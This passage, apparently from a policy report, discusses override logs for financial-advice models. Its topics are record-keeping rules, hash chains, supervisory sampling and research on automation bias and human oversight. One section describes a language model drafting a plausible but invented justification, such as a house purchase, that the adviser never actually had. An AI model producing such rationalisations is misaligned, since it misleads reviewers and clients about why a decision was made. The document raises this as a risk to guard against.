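Recording a figure before seeing the model's recommendation takes time, because the adviser has to think through a portfolio that the firm bought software to propose. The adviser may then stick to that first figure out of pride. Some advisers will enter 60% to 80% for every client, a range so wide that it fits most of them and is useless as evidence. The method also doesn't suit drafted reports, because the adviser would have to write the report that the software is meant to draft. A firm could use the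 method only for large portfolios and a random sample of the rest.

The newest option is to have a language model draft the reason from the meeting transcript and the difference between the two portfolios. For the 62-year-old client, it might write that she needs £180,000 for a house by September 2027, so the adviser has kept that sum in cash. The adviser could approve this draft in a few seconds, which would largely remove the extra work of overriding. The draft would probably also be clearer than what most advisers type at the end of a meeting.

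But the draft may give a reason the adviser never had. Suppose the adviser cut equities out of a general dislike of them, and the transcript mentions the client's plan to buy a house. A language model asked to explain the cut will very likely cite the house, and the adviser then approves a good explanation for a bad decision. People reading a file can make the same mistake. Slight and colleagues reviewed 80 overrides that prescribers had marked "other" without explanation, and found a potential reason in the notes for 70 of them. Those may have been the prescribers' reasons, but a long enough file will contain a potential reason for almost any decision.

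A firm that uses drafted reasons should have the adviser choose a code and type a few words before the draft appears. It should keep those words alongside the draft and label the drafted text as such. Each fact in the draft should link to a source from before the decision, such as the recording at 14:22 in the example, and if there is none, the software should leave the reason blank. These steps would stop a language model from inventing a detail such as the house, but they would not prove that the house was why the adviser chose 45%. The range the adviser wrote down in the morning is better evidence of that.

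Language models carry less risk when they work on reasons people have already written. *Why do users override alerts?* (2024) describes using one to summarise the comments hospital staff left when they overrode alerts. An advice firm could do the same with a year of free-text reasons, for example to find every mention of a house purchase. If the summary looks wrong, someone can check it against what the advisers wrote.

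## Joining the log to suitability files, supervision and retained records

An override entry is of little use without the records it cites. The entry for the 62-year-old client refers to a fact-find, a meeting recording and the advice she received, and many firms keep these in separate systems. A reviewer who opens the entry five years later has to find the right version of each.

### One override in five systems

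On the morning of 10 March 2026, the advice tool shows the adviser the model's recommendation of 70%, labelled R-01847. That afternoon the client mentions the house, the adviser settles on 45%, and someone corrects the fact-find in the client database. The suitability report (an American firm might write a best-interest note instead) goes out on 12 March. The case then enters the supervisor's queue for possible review, and the archive stores locked copies. The identifiers below are invented.

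| System | What it holds | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Advice tool | The 70%, the inputs and the adviser's reason | Recommendation R-01847, client C-3306, fact-find version 8, meeting M-512, model 4.2 |
| Client database | Both versions of the fact-find, and the recording | Client C-3306, fact-find versions 8 and 9, meeting M-512 |
| Suitability report | The 45% and why it suits her | Report S-774, client C-3306, recommendation R-01847 |
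| Supervisor's queue | Any review and its result | Recommendation R-01847, report S-774, reviewer's staff number |
| Archive | Locked copies of all of these | All of the above, plus a deletion date |

Suppose she complains in 2031 that 45% was too cautious. The reviewer starts with report S-774 and traces it to R-01847 and the model's recommendation of 70%. The model used version 8 of the fact-find, which doesn't mention the house. The log entry refers to 14:22 in recording M-512, where the client mentions it. Version 9 of the fact-find, saved at 15:40, includes the house. The reviewer can trace all this even if the adviser has left the firm.

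The recommendation number in the suitability report is probably the easiest link to leave out, because the report often comes from different software. Without the number, the reviewer has to match records by client and date, which fails if the adviser ran the model three times that week. The systems' clocks also have to agree. If the recorder ran an hour fast, the client would seem to have mentioned the house at 15:22, 41 minutes after the adviser decided on 45%.

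European law comes close to requiring these links. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016), which supplements MiFID II, a regulator must be able to "reconstitute each key stage of the processing of each transaction". A firm could argue that an override comes before any transaction and so is not a stage of processing one. That argument is harder to make under the equivalent rule for insurance-based investments, published by the EU's insurance authority EIOPA, because the rule covers "each element" of the record.

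### When the vendor updates the model or keeps the outputs

The label "model 4.2" helps a reviewer only if someone can still run that version, and by 2031 the vendor may offer only version 6. If the reviewer enters the old fact-find into version 6 and gets a different figure from the one in the log, the difference could come from a fault in version 4.2, a new method or new assumptions about markets. The log already preserves the inputs and the output, but the firm should also save the main assumptions on the day the model runs. A language model may draft different text on a second run even if nobody has updated it, so the saved draft is the only good evidence of what the adviser saw.

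The SEC addresses a similar problem in Rule 17a-4, its main rule on how long broker-dealers keep records. According to eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, a firm may regenerate reports on unusual activity in customer accounts when an examiner asks, instead of storing them. But if its system has changed, it must explain each change that affected the report. If it can't reproduce the report, it must supply the parameters that generated it. A dated list of changes to an advice model would be useful for the same reason.

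If only the vendor holds the model's outputs, the firm may lose them when the contract ends. Rule 17a-4 makes a broker-dealer responsible for its required records even when another company stores them. The storage company must also file a written undertaking with the SEC to give examiners access, but it can file a different form if the firm can reach the records without the company's help. *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers*, a letter from the American securities industry's lobby group, SIFMA, reports that some cloud providers refuse to give these undertakings. Whether the model's 70% is a required record is arguable, but the firm can avoid most of the problem by exporting each output to an archive it controls.

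### Non-rewriteable storage, audit trails and hash chains

Write once, read many (WORM) storage stops anyone from rewriting or erasing a record until its retention period ends, so a correction has to be a new record. Broker-dealers had to use this format for electronic records until the SEC amended Rule 17a-4 in 2022.

The amendment added an alternative in paragraph (f) of the rule, which allows a system to let people change records if it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must include every modification and deletion, its date and time, who made it where applicable, and enough information to re-create the original record.

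With either format, the system must automatically verify that its storage processes are complete and accurate. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) says the audit trail doesn't need to capture every version of information that changes during the day with each purchase or sale. That exception seems to cover running figures, such as how many shares a client holds. A firm shouldn't rely on it to discard the model's first output when an adviser runs the model again.

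Advisory firms have more freedom. Rule 204-2, reproduced in eCFR's *Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers*, requires them to have procedures that reasonably safeguard electronic records from loss, alteration or destruction, to limit access to the records, and to keep a separate duplicate. The EU regulation requires that a regulator can easily see any correction and what the record contained before the correction, whatever technology the firm uses.

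None of these rules asks for a hash chain, a third method that a firm can add to either format. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. In a chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(xᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the entry, hᵢ its fingerprint and H the hash function. A toy version is simple enough to check on paper. Start from 0, add the entry's figure to the previous fingerprint, square the result, and keep the remainder after dividing by 997. For the first entry, 70² is 4,900, which leaves 912.

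| Entry | Figure | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes 70 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model's equity share | 70 | 912 | 506 |
| 2. Adviser's decision | 45 | 603 | 513 |
| 3. Advice sent | 45 | 167 | 300 |

If someone later changes the 70 to 50 to make the override look minor, the altered entry gives a fingerprint of 506, and the mismatch with the stored 912 reveals the change. A more careful person would recalculate all three fingerprints, which would change the last one from 167 to 300. The auditor could still detect this if the firm had given it the original 167 on 12 March. Without an outside copy, anyone who controls the whole system can rewrite the chain unnoticed. Real systems fingerprint the full text of each entry with a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

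A hash chain does not show who changed an entry or what it originally contained, so on its own it would not satisfy Rule 17a-4. Blockchains link records in much the same way, and American regulators are becoming more open to them. Jones Day's *Recordkeeping in the Blockchain Era* (2026) describes an SEC proposal of 1 September to let transfer agents, which keep registers of who owns a security, hold those registers on a blockchain, but the proposal does not cover advice records.

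WORM storage is evidence that a record is the one the firm stored. An audit trail is evidence of who changed the record and when, provided nobody could switch the trail off. A hash chain with an outside copy is evidence that no entry has changed since the firm handed over that copy. None of them proves that the adviser's reason was true. If an adviser cut equities out of dislike for them and typed "house purchase", all three would preserve the false reason.

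### How long to keep the records

No rule sets a retention period for override logs in financial advice, so a firm has to work from the periods for the most similar records. In Britain, these periods come from FCA rules that replaced the British copy of the EU regulation, *Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*, on 23 October 2025 (FCA, 2025).

The FCA's *SYSC 9* (2024) requires firms to keep records that let the FCA check whether they have met their duties to clients. An older copy of the rule, in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Record-keeping*, sets a minimum retention period of five years for MiFID business. GRIP's *FCA SYSC 9.1*, a summary from the archiving company Global Relay, gives the same figure for the current version. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the retention period under the AI Act.

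| Firm | Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| US broker-dealer (Rule 17a-4) | Customer account information and Reg BI records | 6 years after the firm collects or updates the information, or after the account closes if that is earlier |
| US broker-dealer (Rule 17a-4) | Business communications, including internal ones, and any approvals of them | 3 years |
| US broker-dealer (Rule 17a-4) | Reports on unusual activity in customer accounts | 18 months, unless the firm can regenerate them |
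| US advisory firm (Rule 204-2) | Written communications about recommendations, and records of orders | 5 years from the end of the fiscal year of the last entry |
| EU firm under MiFID II (Regulation 2017/565) | Client agreements | The length of the client relationship |
| EU firm under MiFID II (Regulation 2017/565) | Recorded calls and electronic communications that the rules cover | 5 years from creation, or up to 7 if the regulator asks |
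| EU firm under MiFID II (Regulation 2017/565) | Other records under Article 72 | No number of years in the article |
| UK firm (FCA rules) | Records of MiFID business | 5 years |
| UK firm (FCA rules) | Suitability records for insurance-based investments | 5 years, or longer in some cases |
| UK firm (FCA rules) | Other records | Generally as long as they are relevant to their purpose |
| Deployer of high-risk AI (EU AI Act, Article 26) | Logs the system generates, if the deployer controls them | 6 months; financial institutions keep them with their financial-services records |

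Because of these differences, a firm can delete some records of a case years before others. Suppose an American broker-dealer gave the advice to the 62-year-old client, and a supervisor discussed the 45% with the adviser by email. The firm has to keep the information about the house purchase until March 2032, but it may delete the email in March 2029. If it deletes each record as soon as it can, then for three years it will have a record of her plan to buy a house but no explanation of how that plan affected the advice.

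The solution is to keep every record in a linked case for the longest period that applies to any of them, here until March 2032. A firm that is both a broker-dealer and an advisory firm doesn't need two copies, because a broker-dealer record that is substantially the same satisfies Rule 204-2. The AI Act's six-month retention period would rarely matter to an advice firm, since financial rules set how long it keeps the logs and few advice models are high-risk.

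These periods are minimums. European and British data protection law bars firms from keeping personal data longer than they need it, so a firm should delete the whole case when the longest period ends, unless a complaint or lawsuit is still open.

American retention periods could soon change. InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs* reports that the lobby group wants both broker-dealers and investment advisers to keep communications for three years. *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* (Corso, 2026) reported on 30 November that the SEC had told the White House it could soon propose lighter rules for advisory firms.

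### Approval before the advice, and sampling afterwards

No regulator seems to have specified which overrides of an advice model need a supervisor's approval. The Emirati rules that require approval of each override apply to banks. FINRA suggests human review but leaves the method to firms. Baker Donelson's *FINRA's GenAI Playbook* advises firms to be ready to demonstrate that review, particularly in regulated work. The EU regulation requires firms to check records of orders periodically, including relevant conversations, in proportion to the risk.

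Advice firms have published little about their own practice, and none seems to have published its approval rules for overrides. Dani Fava, an executive at the American wealth management firm Carson Group, told InvestmentNews that a person reviews everything the firm's AI produces for clients. This description doesn't specify who does the reviewing or what happens when the reviewer disagrees with the AI.

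Firms could reasonably require a supervisor's approval before the advice goes out when an override adds risk, costs the client more, pays the firm more, or involves something hard to reverse, such as an annuity. These overrides either create a conflict of interest or could do harm that a later review cannot undo. The adviser in the invented case could recommend 45% without approval. If the client had asked for 85%, the supervisor would see the model's 70%, the proposed 85%, the reason and the evidence, then approve the advice, refuse it or ask a question. The supervisor's decision should be a separate dated entry, so nobody confuses it with the adviser's reason.

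*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight. The evidence it lists includes a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, what triggers an intervention and where a case goes next, all of which the supervisor's entry could record.

Supervisors can sample the remaining overrides after the event, and they should sample acceptances too. The earlier example had 60 overrides and 940 acceptances a year. If 12 of those overrides need prior approval, reading a quarter of the other 48 adds 12 cases, and reading a random 5% of the acceptances adds 47.

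Suppose 19 of the 940 acceptances were mistakes because the model lacked an important fact. Each has a 95% chance of being left out of a 5% sample, so the chance that the sample misses all of them is about 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. Doubling the sample to 94 cuts this to about 14%. A British firm that reviews 30% of its files, the typical share for initial advice, would almost certainly include at least one of the mistakes. But the reviewer would recognise it only by comparing the model's inputs with what the client said, so the reviewer should have the log entry open alongside the file.

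A firm can also search for likely mistakes, such as acceptances where the meeting transcript mentions a house but the fact-find shows no planned withdrawals. It should report these separately from the random sample, because they are more likely to be wrong than other cases and would exaggerate the error rate.

### Costs and objections

A client who sues or complains may obtain the log, and firms already hold far more records than they want to search. SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) reports that storing communications costs each broker-dealer between $80,000 and about $37 million a year. It also reports that 44% of firms had not permanently deleted messages they had decided they didn't need. These figures come from small, informal surveys by a group that wants lighter rules, and at least one total looks wrong. SIFMA says large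 firms keep over 1 trillion communications a year, but its figure of 28 million on a typical weekday comes to about 7 billion a year for one firm.

An override log with 1,000 short entries adds almost nothing to that volume. A more serious drawback is that a bad reason in the log could lose the firm a case it would otherwise have won. A firm can reduce this risk by having a supervisor review weak reasons while there is still time to correct the advice. Some risk remains, but it falls on firms whose advisers had poor reasons.

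Hindsight is harder to deal with. A reviewer who knows that shares rose 20% after the meeting may well find 45% in shares too cautious. The log's timestamps help by showing what the adviser knew at the time, which is the standard for judging a recommendation under Reg BI. Within the firm, reviewers can judge the adviser's reason before they see how the investments performed. A court or an ombudsman will usually know the outcome from the start, so the firm has to rely on the timestamps.

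The log also puts clients' privacy at risk, because free-text reasons can mention illness, divorce or a relative's debts. Firms may be tempted to keep such details for other purposes. InvestmentNews' *AI gives reason for advisors to keep client records longer* (2026) describes the value of giving AI systems records that firms once deleted after five years. A firm should limit who can read the log and decide in advance what it may use the entries for. Rule 204-2 lets advisory firms use codes instead of names for clients whose investments they supervise, but under European law a coded record is still personal data if the firm can trace it to the client.

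Deleting an entry would break a hash chain. To avoid this, the firm can store the free text separately and put only a hash of it in the chain. The hash should be calculated with a secret random number so that nobody can test guesses at the text. The firm can then delete the text and the number on schedule and leave the chain intact. With WORM storage, however, a firm that sets too long a retention period may be unable to delete the record early.

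Advisers may object to being monitored through the log, and one who expects trouble for overriding may give the client the model's 70% to avoid attention. Software that searches the log to evaluate advisers could count as a high-risk system under the AI Act, in which case the employer must inform workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace. Every firm should tell its advisers who reads the log and why, and should not tie pay to override rates. These steps only partly answer the objection, because a manager who reads an adviser's overrides will still form an opinion of that adviser.

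The burden is probably heaviest for small firms. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Advisers Hoarding Records for Five More Years* (2026) cites an SEC estimate that complying with Rule 204-2 already takes each advisory firm about 185 hours a year. Writing 60 override reasons at two minutes each would add two hours, but linking five systems could cost far more than a small firm can justify. A sole adviser could instead save the model's output in the client's file, with a dated note on any departure. The advice tool's list of past runs could then be used to count acceptances. Nobody else at such a firm can approve an override, so the adviser might pay an outside compliance consultant to read ten cases a quarter, including some acceptances.

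## When advisers follow a model they should have questioned

An adviser could hear about the house and still recommend the model's 70% in equities. The log would record an acceptance, just as it does when an adviser checks a sound recommendation and agrees with it. This adviser would have made what psychologists call a commission error, acting on a wrong output despite having better information. Automation bias covers both commission errors and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. For example, a firm's software might flag clients who will soon need cash but miss this client because her fact-find is incomplete. An adviser who relies on the flags may then never ask what she plans to spend.

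### Why people stop checking

The usual explanation for following a model without questioning it is limited attention. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when their mental workload is high.

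Skipping checks can also look sensible. If a check takes ten minutes and the model makes a serious mistake in 2% of cases, an adviser would spend over eight hours checking for each mistake found, and the client would get the benefit.

A system's good record may also make people less careful. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, describe a laboratory study in which a system that had been working well began to give faulty advice. All the participants had become complacent to some extent. But Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found no such effect over a shorter period. They asked 2,784 online crowdworkers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong made no meaningful difference to how people handled the next seven. Three figures may be too few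 to build trust, and an adviser may see hundreds of recommendations.

Shared responsibility is another proposed cause. Adensamer and colleagues point out that staff often remain responsible for their decisions after managers introduce a system the staff did not choose and may only partly understand. Some staff avoid the system, and others who have little say accept its output without question.

Language models may add another cause, because the fluent explanations that come with their advice make it seem more credible. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* makes this claim but does not test it. The claim is plausible for drafted suitability reports, where a well-written paragraph supporting 70% could discourage an adviser from asking what is missing.

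### The flight simulator experiments

Much of the early evidence comes from simulated flying. In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates kept an aircraft on target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and gave them instructions. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

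The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. On average, students followed 3.92 of them, even though the correct information was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of students followed all six. Those who felt the aid relieved them of responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

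Yet the aid improved performance overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. A portfolio model could similarly improve a firm's advice on average while causing advisers to make mistakes they would not have made alone. The firm would need to find those mistakes, but they would be a poor reason to abandon the model.

The students had no professional duty to anyone, and the simulator was new to them. An adviser has more at stake but less help in spotting a conflict, because no gauge shows the client's remark about a house next to the 70%.

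### What newer studies of professionals found

Automation bias persists with newer systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. But nobody seems to have published an experiment in which licensed financial advisers receive wrong recommendations from a current AI system, so the evidence has to come from studies of people in other jobs.

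In the most closely related large experiment in finance, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023, 705 from banking and the rest from human resources (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a simulated loan or job, and could earn more by choosing well. Some decided alone, while others saw grades from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. Both were conventional statistical models, not language models.

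The researchers told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. Participants still followed it as readily as others followed the fair one, and it shifted their choices against women and Italians. However, even when the model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the behaviour to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. This is worrying for an advice firm because it means a model can influence people who often disagree with it. An adviser who overrides 45% of recommendations may still be acting on a fault in the model when accepting the other 55%.

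In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o, which several newer models have since surpassed. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. This group scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with about 85% for the group whose advice had no planted errors. Part of the gap could be because the first group lacked good advice on those three cases. No physicians worked without advice, so the trial does not show that they would have done better alone.

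The crowdworkers in Beck's study were not finance professionals, and the researchers wrote the "AI" suggestions themselves. But the study shows which errors people catch. Participants corrected 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of errors that they had to understand the rules for valid figures to spot. The error in the house purchase case is probably closer to this last group, because "70%" doesn't look wrong until the adviser thinks about when the client will need her money.

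### Which remedies help

Explaining a model to people does not always help them catch its errors. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, cites an experiment in which a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants identify the bias. But *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. Someone who knows that a model is biased may still not know which of its outputs to reject. An advice firm might do better with a screen that lists the client facts behind the recommendation, such as "no planned withdrawals", so that the adviser can compare them with what the client said.

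Confidence scores would do little to help the client in the invented case. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that showing crowdworkers a model's confidence helped them judge when to trust it, but did not make the decisions they reached with it more accurate. They suggested that people also need knowledge the model lacks. The adviser has such knowledge here, but the model's confidence score would not show when it mattered, because the model has no information about the house that could lower its confidence in the 70% figure.

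Training has to be specific, and even then it may not be enough. Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students, compared three sets of instructions. The aid gave six wrong directives under each set.

| What students learned | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to make omission and commission errors with such aids | 2.59 |

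Only the last group made significantly fewer commission errors than the others, and its training did not reduce omission errors. Displaying the word "Verify" with every directive had no effect, which is discouraging for firms that rely mainly on a line telling advisers to check the output. The physicians in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its answers critically, but planted errors still lowered their scores.

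In the same experiment, two students working together made as many errors as one working alone. The second student also had multiplication problems to solve, but supervisors in advice firms have other work too. A supervisor who reads the case later, without first seeing the model's figure, might do better than one who watches the same screen, though Skitka did not test this.

Forming a view before seeing a model's output changes behaviour, but not always for the better. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. An adviser's initial range for equities is therefore more useful to a firm as evidence of what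 the adviser thought than as a way to improve the decision.

Requiring extra work only from people who disagree can discourage them from disagreeing. In Beck's study, half of the participants had to type the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They made fewer corrections, accepting more wrong figures but also changing fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, though the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. A log that asks for reasons only on overrides could likewise lead advisers to accept more bad recommendations and override fewer good ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Putting money meant for a house into shares could harm the client far more than unnecessarily cutting the allocation to shares from 70% to 68%.

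### Having to answer for a decision

Accountability seems to be among the more promising remedies, but it matters what people are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students using a flight simulator made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 undergraduates an aid for identifying targets in simulated combat. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable.

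Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that, unlike with the students, imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference. In a later analysis of the data, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place, so this is weak evidence that a firm could make advisers feel accountable by having them fill in a form. Pilots are also already responsible for their passengers' lives, so the accountability imposed in the experiment may have added little. Licensed advisers have existing duties too, and may resemble the pilots more than the students.

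In their research review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thought only under fairly narrow conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should be well informed, and interested in accuracy and in how people reached the decision rather than how it turned out. Otherwise people tend to say what the audience wants to hear or defend what they have already done.

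In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla raise the similar concern that anticipating a third party's preferences can make decisions worse. Asking advisers to justify their decisions could increase automation bias if they believe compliance staff prefer the model's figure.

Good evidence from forecasting supports the other side. Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Those who answered for their results became more accurate than those who answered for their methods, and the gap grew over time. Answering for methods did more to help people share what they knew, and answering for both brought some of the benefits of each.

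Judging people by how they decide and judging them by results have different effects, and neither is always better. The forecasters answered many questions and soon learned whether they were right, whereas investment results come slowly and mostly reflect the market. Judging advisers by how they decided is therefore the better choice for individual recommendations, though nobody seems to have compared the two approaches with advisers who use a model. Paying for results may not help much. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of Beck's crowdworkers had no meaningful effect, though a bonus that small is a weak test.

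If a firm asks for reasons only after an adviser clicks "accept", the adviser will probably look for facts that support the choice. Advisers are more likely to check a recommendation while the advice can still change if they know beforehand that the firm may ask about any recommendation and that the reviewer has no preference for acceptance.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. Green argues that the problem lies in the policies, because they depend on people spotting and correcting bad outputs, which the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably. The policies therefore offer little protection, but they make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system, because it can point to the person in charge of checking.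 When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

Green wants an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. He wants the public to then be able to review the case before the agency goes ahead. He does not propose removing people and letting the algorithm decide.

Green's argument also applies to an advice firm that knows its fact-find has no question about house purchases. The firm might not add one because "an adviser reviews every recommendation". On Green's view, a log could make this worse. The firm would have thousands of acceptances with an adviser's name on each, and so plenty of evidence about whom to blame, but its advisers would be no better at noticing the gap.

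The article in The Parliament Magazine gives an example of oversight working, in which British child welfare experts corrected erroneous algorithmic advice, but it accepts that human oversight fails in many applications. It argues that the law should require tests of oversight, a position close to Green's. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's own account of the hiring and lending study, also concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

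Financial advice also differs from government decisions because the client can refuse the recommendation and, in the EU, the firm remains responsible for suitability when a system produces it. But these protections are limited. A client who trusts her adviser is unlikely to refuse the recommended 70% because of a gap in a form she has forgotten, and the firm's legal responsibility helps her only after she has lost money and complained.

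The most persuasive reply is that the adviser may be the only one who hears about the house. Green's evidence is strongest where people try to improve on a model using the same information the model uses. An adviser who talks to the client can learn things that are not available to the model, and a firm can reasonably rely on that. The firm has much less reason to expect the same adviser to notice a slightly wrong volatility estimate inside the optimiser, so it has to test the model for that kind of fault.

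On this more favourable view of oversight, a firm can use the log to see what advisers add to the model and to find facts the fact-find should have covered. Someone who shares Green's view could still want a log, but as evidence for deciding whether to keep using the model. A firm that only counts signatures cannot use the log for either purpose.

### How automation bias looks in the log

Suppose a model gives three advisers 100 recommendations each, and six of each adviser's recommendations are seriously wrong. The figures are invented.

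| Adviser | Wrong recommendations overridden | Sound recommendations overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each case carefully | 6 of 6 | 0 of 94 | 6% |
| Accepts everything | 0 of 6 | 0 of 94 | 0% |
| Overrides on a hunch | 0 of 6 | 6 of 94 | 6% |

The careful adviser and the one who follows hunches have the same override rate, although only the careful adviser caught any of the model's mistakes. An override rate of 0% looks suspicious, but the careful adviser would also have one in a quarter when the model made no mistakes. The log records the six harmful acceptances in the same way as the 94 sound ones.

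The time an adviser spends on one entry is weak evidence of whether they judged it well. In Beck's study, people spent about 55 seconds on a figure whether they judged it correctly or not. In the fuller analysis, people who took longer over the whole task were somewhat more accurate, so unusually fast advisers may deserve a closer look.

To find cases where advisers accepted harmful recommendations, a firm needs to identify wrong recommendations without relying on the adviser's response. It could review meeting recordings or plant test cases with known faults.

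Omission errors are even harder to detect because there may be no log entry to review. If the software never flagged the client's need for cash, it made no recommendation, and the adviser had nothing to accept or override. A reviewer would have to start from the clients, for example by listing everyone who sold investments at short notice to pay for something, and then check whether the software had flagged their need for cash beforehand.

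## When advisers disagree with a model, and whether their overrides help

An adviser who overrides a model may correct its mistake or replace good advice with worse advice. The closest test of this in finance is *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), in which bankers at a large German savings bank had the final say over AI investment advice before it went to customers.

### Bankers with the final say

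The bank was considering whether to let customers invest in personal loans. The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict whether a borrower would default. The network used seven facts about each loan, including the amount, the interest rate, and the borrower's income and occupation. Its predictions were correct for 73% of loans outside the training data.

In September 2021, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, drawn at random from a set of 24. They rated each loan's risk on a seven-point scale and said whether a typical customer should invest. They then saw the AI's risk rating and could revise both answers. Two of each banker's recommendations were picked at random, and the banker earned €10 for each correct one.

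After seeing the AI's risk rating, the bankers moved closer to its assessments but still often differed from them. Their investment recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time, up from 58.5% before, and the average gap between their risk ratings and the AI's fell from 1.42 points to 0.93. The remaining 30% is not quite an override rate, because the researchers did not show the bankers the AI's advice on whether to invest. A banker who advised against a loan might not have known that the AI favoured it.

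The bankers' final recommendations were right about 3 percentage points less often than the AI's, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not reduce the quality of the advice, which is a slightly stronger claim than a sample of 27 supports. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the result is compatible with the bankers making the advice anywhere from 8 points worse to 2 points better.

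For the customer stage, the researchers picked ten of the loans and used the bankers' most common answer on each. That answer differed from the AI's recommendation on two of them.

| | Loan to a care worker | Loan to an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and term | €5,000 over 3 years | €30,000 over 5 years |
| Interest rate | 19.99% | 15.99% |
| Borrower's income | €25,000 | €97,200 |
| AI's recommendation | Invest | Don't invest |
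| Bankers' recommendation | Don't invest | Invest |
| Outcome | No default | No default |

The bankers disagreed with the AI on two of the ten loans. They were wrong about the care worker and right about the engineer, so they and the AI each got seven loans right. The bankers may have put more weight on income than the AI did, but two loans are far too few to tell.

### What the banker's involvement did to customers

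For each loan, customers at two branches then received €100 to invest or keep, and decided once alone and once with advice. The researchers dropped seven careless respondents, leaving 130. They told 45 that the advice came from an AI and 42 that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI. The other 43 got the same advice as the second group, but with no mention of AI.

Customers followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when they knew a banker had worked on it with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. On the four loans where both groups received identical advice, 79% of decisions matched it in the banker group and 68% in the AI group. Hiding the AI's role made no significant difference.

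In a follow-up online experiment, 87 people all received the same advice and heard that it was right about 70% of the time. They followed it more often, by about 7 points, if a banker had been involved. The experiment found no support for the obvious explanation that customers expected a banker and an AI together to be more accurate. The effect seemed to come from emotional trust in the adviser, and only among people who were unsure of their own decisions.

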